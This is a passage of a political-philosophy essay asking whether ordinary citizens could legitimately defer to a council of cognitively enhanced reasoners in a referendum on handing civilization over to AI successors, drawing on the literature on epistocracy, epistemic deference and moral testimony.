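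An emergency would change this less than it seems. Suppose a plague threatened everyone and only the council understood it. Citizens would be wrong to ignore the council's quarantine instructions, but that would not oblige them to accept its decision about succession. Hall (2024) makes a similar point against Estlund's whole theory in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*. He argues that an urgent task may require people to follow someone's lead, but they need not consent to the leader's authority and have reason to follow only the orders that serve the task.

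Hall adds that normative consent, if it worked, would favour epistocracy. If people must consent to democracy because it helps solve a grave moral problem, they have a stronger duty to consent to any procedure that solves the problem better. Estlund can resist this only by saying that someone with a qualified view would doubt the better procedure. Normative consent therefore does not by itself protect unenhanced citizens, and Estlund's case against the council still depends on reasonable doubt.

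### Removing the incompetent

Brennan's competence principle avoids the expert/boss fallacy, the inference from expertise to authority, because it only takes power away. The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his example of a nutritionist, who may not force a diet on anyone even if she knows it would do them good. Brennan calls his premise the anti-authority tenet.

Anyone who takes votes away must justify it with a claim about the people who lose them that no qualified view could deny, as in Estlund's example of a literacy test. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the qualified acceptability requirement, but he argues that it is still less unjust in itself than universal suffrage and would probably produce more just results. He is weighing one injustice against another, while Estlund treats the requirement as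 a condition that any permissible rule must meet.

Hall thinks Brennan's side need not concede so much. He agrees that any list of experts will be open to reasonable objection. But he argues that some people are so plainly ignorant of politics that nobody with a qualified view could deny it, and that a state could exclude them and let everyone else vote. That is plausible for somebody who cannot name a single party or office. But the more obvious the ignorance has to be, the fewer people the rule excludes and the less it can improve the result.

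If the government excluded every voter who could not follow the argument, only the council would be left to vote in the referendum. Brennan's approach of excluding the incompetent would then give power to the same people as the expert/boss fallacy would, and everyone else could reasonably ask for the same justification in either case.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund considers too few kinds of epistocracy and that his argument does not rule them all out. He still agrees that greater expertise does not always justify greater authority, even when the expertise is not in doubt, because the options open to a society may depend on who decides. Suppose the council always picks the best option available and the voters always pick the second best. If the council's options are worth 60 and 40, and the voters' options are worth 100, 80 and 50, the voters'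 choice is worth 80 and the council's is worth 60.

This could easily happen with succession. A slow handover, with people supervising the AI successors for several generations, might be the safest kind, but it would need the willing work of millions of unenhanced people. They might do that work after a vote they regarded as their own but refuse if the council ordered it, leaving the council to choose between an abrupt handover and none. Lippert-Rasmussen calls his argument modest, and it does fail wherever the experts' options are at least as good as the voters'. But people can accept it without doubting that the council reasons better.

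### If nobody could reasonably doubt the council

Would Estlund's objection still apply if for a thousand years the council had cured every disease and settled every war that citizens brought to it, and no sane person denied that its members reasoned better than anyone else?

Whether the council's record answers reasonable doubts about its rule depends on what the record has proved. Lister, who sets out the possible doubts more fully than Estlund does, notes that a reasonable person might doubt the experts' knowledge, doubt their good will, or suspect that some bias cancels out what they know. A thousand years of cures shows that the council knows how to cure people. It is weaker evidence of good will towards unenhanced people on a question where the council's interests may differ from theirs, just as a patient can trust a doctor completely about an illness and still want someone else to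 handle her claim on the patient's estate. The record is even weaker evidence that enhancement has not distorted the members' view of what humanity is worth.

If the council could remove all these doubts, however, the demographic objection would no longer apply. A citizen could still accept the council's wisdom, good will and freedom from bias but object to being ruled by it. The qualified acceptability requirement allows her objection, since it covers objections of every kind. But she is now relying on the value of governing herself together with others, and that value needs its own defence.

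In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a conference draft, Estlund (2019) asks what could be so important about satisfying every qualified view, including many mistaken ones, if doing so makes decisions far worse and less just. He insists that democrats owe an answer but does not claim to give one there.

Estlund approaches the question through paternalism. Adults have a right to make their own mistakes, but small children do not, because they are far less competent than their parents and would otherwise come to serious harm. Perhaps, then, a large enough gap in competence could also override the right to an equal say in politics. Democracies already have a threshold of competence, since they deny children the vote, which is usually explained by saying that children would vote badly. Estlund thinks the question is why the threshold should stay where it is. The epistocrat's case is also stronger than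 the paternalist's in one respect, because a person who refuses medicine mostly harms herself, whereas a voter helps to rule other people and so has a weaker claim to be left alone.

Two of Estlund's remarks favour the unenhanced. First, a gap in ability is probably not enough by itself, because the weaker party must also fall below some minimum. Second, when a democracy bans a drug for people's own good, the ban binds everyone, and everyone had an equal vote on it, so people can accept such laws without accepting that some citizens should have more power than others. Another weakness of the comparison with children is that parents rule for a limited time and are supposed to raise someone who can do without them, while the council would treat an unenhanced adult as a child for life.

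### Experts whom citizens cannot find

Viehoff thinks democrats can resist epistocracy without deciding whose point of view is qualified. Like Raz, he holds that an expert's orders bind people because obeying them makes up for people's own unreliability. Suppose someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board cannot do the resuscitation himself but can tell you how. You should do what he says because he says it. Obeying him works because you can recognise the doctor and understand his orders far more easily than you could work out the treatment.

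Obeying an expert is pointless if you cannot reliably identify one. Suppose a citizen who relies on her own judgement is right 60 percent of the time, a true expert 90 percent and a convincing impostor 30 percent. If she cannot tell the two apart and picks one at random to obey, she will still be right 60 percent of the time. Viehoff therefore requires that people be able to identify the expert more reliably than they can identify the right answer. For an expert to have political authority, most citizens must also have reason to obey that same expert.

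He doubts that both conditions can hold in politics, because the final question is nearly always moral. You can tell whether a shoe fits without knowing how to make one, but you can tell whether somebody has judged well about justice only by using your own considered view of justice. Citizens with different moral views will therefore pick different experts. They might all agree that a certain person is unbiased or reflective, but too many people have those qualities for them to single out one ruler.

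A child benefits from obeying her parents simply because they are her parents. After several thousand years, citizens might obey a council of the right experts in much the same way, out of custom and without knowing why. Viehoff thinks such customs decay in politics. Power attracts people who will acquire the outward mark of an expert without the wisdom, and subjects who never knew the reason for obeying cannot notice when it no longer applies. The state also watches parents, whereas rulers usually have nobody above them.

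The council's record could weaken this argument. Viehoff allows that you may come to trust another person's moral judgement if, whenever you have had more time to think, you agree with what she first said. A long reflection gives people time to test this. The council could seal its moral conclusions, and citizens could open them a century later, after reaching their own. If the two matched repeatedly, citizens of many outlooks might come to trust the same body. They would still be extending that trust to a conclusion they could never reach themselves. But if the council's record were a reliable guide to such conclusions, Viehoff's objection would no longer apply, and neither would Estlund's. Viehoff acknowledges that his argument depends on facts about pluralistic societies, which he does not expect to change.

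Viehoff also draws a distinction that is useful even if that argument fails. People might have a duty to obey experts as such, or they might have good reason to put experts into offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. Viehoff rejects the duty for politics but accepts some reason to prefer reliable people for office. Voters can therefore elect council members for their ability to reason well. Similarly, Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of epistocratic rule without being open to the demographic objection. The council members' authority would come from winning office and end when they lost it. Viehoff advises more caution about permanent rules, since the abilities an office needs may change over the centuries. A constitution that reserved the question of succession for enhanced reasoners would take that risk.

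### Equal power

Estlund discusses three philosophers who object to unequal power even when nobody doubts who knows best. For Thomas Christiano, equal power over political decisions is a public acknowledgement that everyone's interests matter equally, and a citizen's interests do not matter less because she reasons less well. Niko Kolodny holds that people have a claim not to live beneath others in a social hierarchy, and that undemocratic rule puts them in that position. Viehoff, in work that draws on equality, hopes to show that under a proper democracy nobody is subject to anybody else.

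Estlund finds that last hope too optimistic, since an outvoted citizen has to live under laws that other people chose. He thinks democracy makes subjection symmetrical, so that no one has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. Symmetrical subjection differs from an equal share in decisions. A vote on street names gives people power over a result but hardly any over one another, while a vote on speed limits gives them power over everyone who drives.

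People can have equal votes even when they are not equally subject to the outcome. If foreign officials each have one vote on a colony's laws but do not live under those laws, they have power over the colonists that the colonists lack over them. Some council members may be in this position. Suppose the emulated minds could leave for another star system if the AI successors turned out badly, while unenhanced people had to stay. The two groups would then not be equals in the referendum, even if each person had one vote.

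These objections still hold when the council proves that it reasons better, but their weight is then in dispute. Estlund thinks it implausible that equality should outweigh every possible gain in the justice of decisions, and he asks how large a gain it could outweigh. Kolodny's view offers some help because he looks for what makes a hierarchy objectionable in practice, such as its effects on people who share a society. A permanent ruling class of enhanced people would do a great deal of damage of this kind, while a small council that gave one ruling and then dissolved might do little.

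If equality matters this much, it also counts against the succession the council recommends. Humans who lived on after the handover would be subject to AI successors and have no authority over them. A citizen who rejects the council's rule because it would put her beneath other people has at least as strong a reason to vote against succession, unless the successors would share power with her or leave her to govern her own affairs.

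### Experts who set an AI system's values

The handover would also settle what the successors valued. People already face a smaller version of that choice when they decide which values to build into AI systems. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare leaving that decision to moral theories and experts with leaving it to the people the systems affect. They ask whether using experts is a problem because it gives some people illegitimate authority over others or because it illegitimately coerces people.

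They think coercion is usually the more serious worry. A self-driving car that will not exceed a speed limit gives the passenger no command to disobey. If experts chose the limit, they have restricted what she can do without claiming authority over her, so Estlund's question about who made them boss does not quite apply.

Steingrüber and Baum say that anyone who wants to turn this into an argument for democracy must show that an AI system's values can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid it by other means. They find problems with each claim. An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its owner if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by making sure that people always have a choice of systems with different values. Democratic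 procedures also rest on moral assumptions that some people may reject, and the values everyone shares may be too few to guide an AI system.

A choice of systems does not solve the problem of succession, because an unenhanced citizen cannot switch to another system once AI successors control civilization. The objection from coercion therefore applies fully, and so does the objection from authority if the successors issue laws and expect people to obey them.

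Steingrüber and Baum also hold that coercion needs a political justification only because people are uncertain about right and wrong. On their view, certainty about the correct values would justify imposing them. Estlund disagrees. His pope may be certain and correct and still have no right to coerce atheists. The disagreement matters in the referendum because the council may be certain while the citizens are not, and its certainty cannot justify a decision to people who cannot share it. Experts who lack certainty could instead use a rule that MacAskill and Ord defend with Krister Bykvist. They would weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choose the option with the highest weighted score. But somebody has to choose the weights, and reasonable people will disagree about those as well.

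Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and they suggest combining the two. For example, the public might say which considerations matter, and experts might add any the public missed. In the referendum, unenhanced citizens could say what they want from the future, and the council could work out which future would provide it. But the council may find that two of the citizens' wishes conflict, for reasons only its members can follow. The citizens would then have to take the council's word that they must give up one.

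## The case that citizens can defer and still govern

Most voters who want to cut carbon emissions have never checked a climate model, and few would say they govern themselves any less for that. They practise epistemic deference, which means believing something because a better-placed judge believes it, without assessing the reasons themselves. If this everyday deference is compatible with democracy, unenhanced citizens could perhaps rely on the council for what they cannot check, provided they choose society's aims and keep control over whom they trust.

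### Believing what one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them. He argues that you can have good reason to believe something if you have good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. A patient may know that her cardiologist has the right training and has done the right tests. Her evidence is about the cardiologist rather than her heart, but her belief in the diagnosis is still rational.

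Hardwig thinks this holds even for people who could never carry out the inquiry or understand its results. He himself struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that no amount of study would enable him to follow the evidence for relativity, though he believes the theory anyway. Unenhanced citizens are in much the same position with the council's argument. Hardwig adds that if it were irrational to believe things without being able to follow the evidence, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

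Experts depend on other people's word too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving charmed particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

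Hardwig's view has a political drawback, because laypeople may raise objections but only experts can judge whether those objections are any good. A layperson may therefore have to accept that her objection fails even though it still seems good to her. If the same rule applied to the referendum, citizens could question the council's argument, but the council would decide whether their objections succeeded. Hardwig allows one large exception, which is that people may refuse to defer if they have grounds to think that an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. He also grants that when experts disagree, a layperson should suspend belief if she can. Since humanity can safely wait, a citizen who suspends belief about succession has a good reason to vote no for now.

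Laypeople sometimes achieve more than this. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) cites ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists who successfully challenged credentialed experts on highly technical matters. It adds that such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and have a very narrow scope. The activists succeeded partly by learning how clinical trials work. Unenhanced citizens cannot learn the council's argument the same way, but they could still challenge its assumptions about their lives.

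### Evidence about the experts

Hardwig describes trust in experts as blind. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that blind deference is incompatible with self-government because people who defer blindly have no control over those they trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that trust need not be blind, since someone who cannot answer a question may still be able to tell which of two disagreeing experts deserves more trust. He lists five kinds of evidence that person could use: the arguments the two experts give, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records.

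An expert's argument consists mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. The novice can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. An enhanced speaker could presumably outargue an ordinary opponent on either side of a question, so citizens would learn little from such a debate. They might learn more from a debate between two council members, and researchers have begun testing whether weaker judges can learn from stronger debaters.

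Credentials and other appraisals of competence would help citizens less. Goldman points out that a credential shows that established experts approve of a person's methods and grasp of the basic facts. Only enhanced examiners could certify an enhanced reasoner's work at the highest level, and a citizen who doubts the council will doubt those examiners too.

Interests are easier to investigate. Goldman cites research by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs in 1999. They found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. People can see why that difference matters without understanding oncology. Citizens could likewise find out which council members stood to gain from succession. They would find it much harder to detect a bias that all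 the members shared, because the members' agreement would hide it.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whom to trust. In 2001 hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly makes correct predictions that other people can check only later, she must have knowledge that they lack. Luck is an especially poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of thousands.

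The question of succession lacks both advantages. It has two possible answers, so a guess could well be right, and if the right answer ever becomes obvious, that will be after the handover. Citizens could instead ask the council to predict how health, crime and public contentment would change if an AI system governed one city for fifty years, and to seal its figures until the trial ended. Accurate predictions would show that the council understood AI government, but not that humanity ought to give up governing itself.

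### Five opinions or one

Agreement among experts can be very strong evidence. Suppose a citizen thinks the council's argument is as likely to be sound as not. Five experts then examine it independently. Each approves 80 percent of sound arguments and 20 percent of unsound ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by four. If all five approve, the odds rise from even to 1,024 to 1.

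Now suppose the five are copies of one emulated mind and reason identically. The first approval raises the odds to 4 to 1. The other four approvals leave the odds unchanged, because the copies would have approved whether or not the first was mistaken.

Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a second person's agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

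P(second approves | first approves and argument is sound) ÷ P(second approves | first approves and argument is unsound)

If the second person copies the first, she is certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so her agreement does not change the odds that he is right. The same is true if she follows him only 80 percent of the time, as long as she does so equally often when he is right and when he is wrong. Her agreement raises the odds only if she would have caught some of his mistakes. If she approves 90 percent of the sound arguments that he approves but only 45 percent of the unsound ones, her agreement doubles the odds from 4:1 to 8:1. She can even start from his reasoning, as long as she looks for flaws he missed.

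Citizens might not know how independent the council members are. The table shows the same five experts under two assumptions, that they are fully independent or that they are exact copies of one another.

| Chance that the five are copies | Odds that the argument is sound after all five approve it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1% | About 143 to 1 |
| 10% | About 18 to 1 |
| 50% | About 6 to 1 |
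| 100% | 4 to 1 |

Even a slight suspicion that the experts are copies of one another makes a large difference. Five independent experts would all approve an unsound argument about 3 times in 10,000, while five copies would all approve it one time in five. So if all five approve an unsound argument, they are probably copies.

Counting votes can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose five copies approve the argument and two independent members of equal ability reject it. The copies together count as one member and contribute odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, while the other two contribute 16 to 1 against. Overall, the odds are 4 to 1 that the argument is unsound, although the vote was five to two in favour. A council that wanted citizens to trust its agreement would have to disclose which members were copies and have the members examine the argument separately before discussing it.

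### What ordinary people can find out

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks whether people could use this kind of evidence in practice. She assumes only that they have a high school education and can search the web, and she does not expect them to look far beyond the first few results. She argues that if citizens can judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree, a policy can be democratically legitimate even though most citizens cannot judge the science behind it.

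Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields and active researchers in the field, to the field's leaders at the top. To judge honesty, people can look for conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents. They should also ask whether scientists are accountable to other inquirers by sharing their data, submitting their work for review and responding to objections. Literature reviews, surveys of experts and statements from scientific academies show whether there is a consensus. Anderson advises people to suspend judgement until there is one.

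Anderson's best example is about responding to objections. Someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils of intermediate species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats his claim. Even people who know no palaeontology can see that he has not answered. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, she notes, he would have been wrong, but his reply would have had the form of a rational answer.

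She found her criteria easy to apply to climate change. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman in which 97 percent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. A rival petition claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences.

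These criteria would work less well for the council. A citizen could still check whether it had reported her own objection fairly. But the higher ranks of expertise depend on recognition by peers, and the council's only peers are other enhanced reasoners. A careless council would fail the test of responsiveness, but a skilfully deceptive one could pass by always producing a reply in the right form. Anderson also trusts a scientific consensus because it unites people with different methods and ways of thinking, but unenhanced citizens might be unable to tell whether the council's members differed in ways that mattered.

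People also don't always use the abilities they have. In Gallup polls that Anderson cites, the share of Americans who thought human activity had caused global warming fell from 61 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2010, while scientists grew more confident. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people fictitious authors with strong academic credentials. When the authors warned of a high climate risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian, communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, but only 23 percent of those with hierarchical, individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. Succession involves people's values at least as much as climate policy does, so many citizens might trust whichever council member agreed with them.

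### Judges who cannot follow the evidence

Courts have long had to decide cases on evidence that judges and jurors cannot assess, such as DNA matches and psychiatric diagnoses. Danaher describes two problems that make each other worse: experts may be biased, and a court that does not understand their evidence cannot filter out the bias. Because courts tend to defer, experts who are there to assist gain some control over the verdict, which Danaher regards as a real case of creeping epistocracy.

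American courts have tried to limit which experts they hear. From 1923, under *Frye v. United States*, a federal court would admit scientific testimony only if the method behind it was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court said judges should consider general acceptance but also ask whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it goes wrong. A judge can answer these questions without deciding whether the drug causes birth defects, but she still has to learn a fair amount about science. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that the law did not require judges to become amateur scientists.

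Danaher thinks enhancement could help judges meet the demands of the *Daubert* test, but that enhancing judges alone might make matters worse. Jurors, lawyers and litigants would then have to trust the judge as well as the witness.

Error rates would be the most useful part of the test in the referendum, because anybody can count mistakes once the right answers are known. Acceptance and review would mostly come from the council's own circle. Danaher suggests elsewhere that blinding experts could reduce their bias. Enhanced reviewers might check separate steps of the argument without knowing who wrote it or that it concerned succession.

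The *Daubert* test also relies on other protections that courts provide. The other side can hire its own expert and cross-examine the first, a higher court can hear an appeal, and a defendant who wrongly pays damages can sometimes get the money back. A referendum could include opposing experts and cross-examination, but perhaps not appeals. Courts are therefore evidence that lay people can control experts, and that much of this control consists of being able to correct mistakes.

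### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives citizens a larger part than deciding whom to believe. He starts from a problem raised by the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that a self-interested citizen has no reason to study politics, because a single vote almost never changes the result. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, Christiano (2012) does not assume that voters are selfish, but he agrees that working out good policy is full-time work and that most people have other jobs.

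He therefore proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy, while experts and politicians work out how to achieve them and what other effects would follow. A voter needn't know how a carbon tax works to decide how much today's society should give up for people who will live in 2200.

The division of labour fails if the people who make decisions ignore the people who know. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón think this happens constantly, and give popular support for minimum wages and trade barriers as examples of voters ignoring economists. Christiano thinks they overstate the problem, partly because people's understanding overlaps. An energy economist knows enough climate science to question a climatologist, a party's policy adviser knows enough economics to question the economist, and a journalist or trade union official can question the adviser. Nobody understands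 the whole, but each person can catch some of the mistakes made by those whose knowledge overlaps with theirs, and voters can hear about them.

That chain works because, as Christiano says, citizens lack time, not native talent. The council differs from citizens in ability, so no chain of clever unenhanced people would reach it. A chain of people with gradually increasing enhancements might reach it if each group could follow most of the next group's reasoning. But if each link passes on a correct account nine times in ten, and nobody further along repairs the errors, only about 35 percent of accounts will still be correct after ten links. Several separate chains would be safer, because citizens could compare what they heard from each.

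The chains would have to be actually independent of one another. Mansbridge (2012) warns in *Deliberative Systems* that public deliberation fails when one part of the system dominates all the others. If every interpreter got her enhancement, job and opinions from the council, citizens would hear the same view from all of them.

Even perfect interpreters would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the disagreement about succession is largely about aims. Two people could agree on everything the successors would do and still disagree about whether humanity should make way for them. If citizens adopt the aim that humans should keep governing themselves, they have already rejected succession, and the council has nothing left to work out. If their aim is simply the best possible future, the council will decide almost everything, because people disagree about which future would be best.

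Citizens could choose something in between by setting conditions. They might permit a handover only if the successors were conscious, every living human could expect a long and good life, and those who wanted to govern themselves had somewhere to do it. The council would report whether a proposed handover met the conditions. Citizens would then know roughly what they had authorised and could refuse a plan that left out a condition.

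This is the most promising way to divide the question, but it does not remove the problem. Whether a machine is conscious may depend on a philosophical argument that unenhanced citizens cannot follow, and what makes a life good is partly a question about aims. Precise conditions leave the council less to decide, but they also make citizens more likely to exclude a future they would have wanted if they had understood it.

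### Letting another's belief replace one's own reasons

Perhaps citizens should defer about aims as well. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies Raz's service conception of authority to belief. Suppose you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by adopting someone else's belief than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski thinks that person's belief should then replace your own reasons about the matter, rather than be weighed against them.

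Arithmetic supports deferring to the council, up to a point. Suppose the council is right about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, a citizen is right about 60 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 42 questions in every 100, and the council will be right about 36 of those. If the citizen always believes the council, she is right 90 percent of the time. If she overrules it in the quarter of their disagreements where she feels most strongly, and the strength of her feelings is unrelated to who is right, her accuracy falls to 82.5 percent. Overruling the council makes her more accurate only if she can identify cases where it is more likely to be wrong than right.

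Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that Zagzebski's view leaves people defenceless when an authority goes badly wrong. Someone who has set her own reasons aside cannot use them to notice that what she hears is monstrous. A defender can reply that this person sets aside only her reasons about the question itself and keeps her reasons for trusting the authority, which a monstrous claim would weaken. But this reply works only if she can tell a monstrous claim from a surprising truth. If the council recommended ending human rule, some citizens would take this as proof that enhancement had corrupted it, while others would say that people consult wiser minds to hear conclusions they would never have reached themselves.

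The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference and applies it to the choice of an AI system's goals. If people wrote down their present values, they might build their mistakes into the future, so he suggests describing a process by which the system could work out better values. One such process is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as their wishes agreed.

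Bostrom's reasoning applies to enhanced people too, but it supports less than it seems to. His principle concerns what a superior mind believes, while citizens know only what the council says it believes. Even if citizens defer to the council about what would happen, they still have to decide how to vote. A citizen could accept that AI successors would be wiser and happier than people and still not want them to replace humanity. To show that she was mistaken, the council would have to claim that she cared about the wrong things, and she would have to trust it on a moral question.

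### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Many philosophers who are happy to defer to doctors hesitate to defer on moral questions. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), discusses people who take someone's word on a moral question even though they know all the other relevant facts. Nobody will find it strange if you believe that a city has two million inhabitants because a friend told you so, but many people will if you believe that eating meat is wrong for that reason alone. McGrath thinks this difference needs an explanation, especially from anyone who holds that moral questions have true answers that some people know better than others.

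The problem with moral deference may be that, as Viehoff points out, people can check a moral expert's verdicts only against their own moral views. If that is the only problem, a council with independent proof of its good moral judgement would deserve deference.

Proving that a source is reliable would not give the people who defer to it moral understanding, which Alison Hills thinks they need to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but learns from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong, and believes her without thinking about it further. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons apply to leather shoes.

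A voter who approved succession on the council's word would be in Eleanor's position. The voter could not tell her children why theirs would be the last generation to govern itself. If the plan changed the day before the handover, she also could not tell whether the reasons for handing over power still held. The second problem is worse for a democracy, because people who do not know why they approved a plan will find it hard to supervise those who carry it out.

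Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, for instance when they suspect anger or self-interest is distorting their judgement, and nobody finds this strange. The comparison with the council is imperfect, since people can usually discuss a friend's advice until they understand the reasons for it.

David Enoch makes a stronger argument in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He describes a voter who tends to support wars that she later considers unjust, and who has a friend with a better record. Enoch thinks it would be wrong for her to ignore the friend's opinion of the next war because she wants to reach her own moral conclusions, since she would be putting other people's lives at greater risk for the sake of her own moral achievement. The same could be true of a voter who dismissed the council's judgement when the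 interests of countless future beings were at stake.

Enoch's argument doesn't always require a voter to follow the better judge's recommendation, though, because the right vote also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a citizen is 90 percent confident that the council is right to recommend a handover now. Voting yes carries a 10 percent chance of a permanent mistake, and voting no carries a 90 percent chance of a needless delay. She should vote yes only if the delay would be more than a ninth as bad as a mistaken handover. If a long delay does as little harm as MacAskill thinks, she could believe the council and still vote to wait. She would have deferred to its judgement of the argument while deciding for herself how much risk to accept.

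## The case that the vote becomes a formality

A citizen who believes the council but votes to wait is still deciding something for herself. Sceptics about the referendum doubt that many citizens would keep even that much control. If people cannot tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one, and the council can answer every worry they raise, the result will be whatever the council recommends. The vote would then be a formality even if officials counted every ballot honestly.

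### Accepting a decision without knowing what one has accepted

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) distinguishes three ways deference can be blind. A voter who knows nothing about an issue is informationally blind. A voter who has no reason to follow one adviser rather than another is reflectively blind. A voter is politically blind if she has no reason to expect the adviser to decide as she would, given her own interests and values, if she had the facts and thought them over. Someone who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is politically blind, because for all she knows that candidate will work against everything she wants.

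Lafont objects to political blindness. A citizen who understands nothing of the council's argument is not politically blind if she has reason to think that the council wants what she wants. But she may be politically blind even if a long record gives her excellent evidence that the council is right nine times in ten, because a correct answer could still go against what she cares about.

The political theorist Robert Goodin put to Lafont the case of a citizen who thinks correctness matters most in a public decision. Such a citizen seems to act on her own values when she follows the most reliable procedure. Lafont denies that even this citizen governs herself. To make a belief your own, Lafont argues, you have to fit it together with your other beliefs, and for that you need to know the reasons behind it. For example, gene editing of human embryos might be permissible because it is harmless,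 because its benefits outweigh its risks, or because utilitarianism is true. Each reason commits a person to different further beliefs. Someone who knows only that the verdict is probably correct cannot tell which of her other beliefs have to change, so in Lafont's view she can obey the decision but cannot make it her own.

The council might favour succession because people would be happier under AI rule, because the successors' lives would matter more than human lives, or because nothing about humanity deserves special protection. A citizen's "yes" vote would not show which of these reasons she had accepted. Accepting that people would be happier might change few of her other opinions, whereas accepting that humanity deserves no special protection might force her to rethink what she owes her own children.

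This argument may also rule out deference that Lafont allows, though. She lets a citizen follow an adviser who shares her values, even if the citizen has no opinion on the issue and doesn't intend to form one. That citizen hasn't fitted the decision together with her other beliefs either. The match between her values and the adviser's must be what makes her deference acceptable. An enhanced reasoner who still shared a citizen's values could therefore decide on her behalf, however hard his reasoning was to follow. Citizens would need evidence that enhancement hadn't changed his values, and even choosing by lottery who is enhanced wouldn't provide it.

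Lafont argues that deferring is undemocratic even when citizens choose it freely. People who authorized a dictator to make every political decision would not live in a democracy, she says, even if they could take the authority back later. Citizens who handed authority to enhanced reasoners might not be able to take it back.

### Reasons that citizens could use

Lafont thinks that people who impose a decision owe a justification to everyone they impose it on, including those they consider plainly wrong. She imagines a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. However weak his objections, the mother should answer them so that he can come to accept the rule instead of merely obeying it. In a second example, the mother forbids a vegan diet. Here the son may have the better case, and if his mother takes him seriously, she may lose the argument. Giving reasons protects the weaker party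 partly because the stronger party might have to change her mind.

The council could answer every objection politely and run very little of that risk. If a citizen's objection rests on a misunderstanding, the council will correct her. If the objection is good, the council has probably already considered it and found a reply she cannot assess.

Rawls's demand for public reasons would not require voters to check every fact, since he allowed them to appeal to the conclusions of science when these are not controversial. The council might claim the same status for its conclusion if all enhanced reasoners accepted it. But an uncontroversial finding about the climate enters political debate as a fact, and people then argue about what to do. The council's conclusion is already about what to do, and it is controversial among the people it would bind.

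Some arguments are hard to discover but easy to check, like the solution to a crossword. If the council's published summary contains an argument of this kind, citizens can judge it for themselves, and the decision's legitimacy does not depend on the part they cannot follow. If the summary convinces only readers who trust the longer argument, it describes the council's reasons but gives citizens no justification they can use.

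Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats such opacity as a defect of legitimacy, however accurate the decisions are. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, in which power is legitimate when those subject to it widely believe that it is exercised rightfully. People who cannot tell why a system acted will tend to see even its correct decisions as arbitrary, and it matters little to them whether the cause is the system's complexity or a company's trade secrets. Rost, by contrast, counts only incomprehensibility as a structural failure. Abiri's main evidence that good service doesn't secure legitimacy is social media. Platforms let vast numbers of people publish, but the public still disputed the right of a few firms to set the rules of speech.

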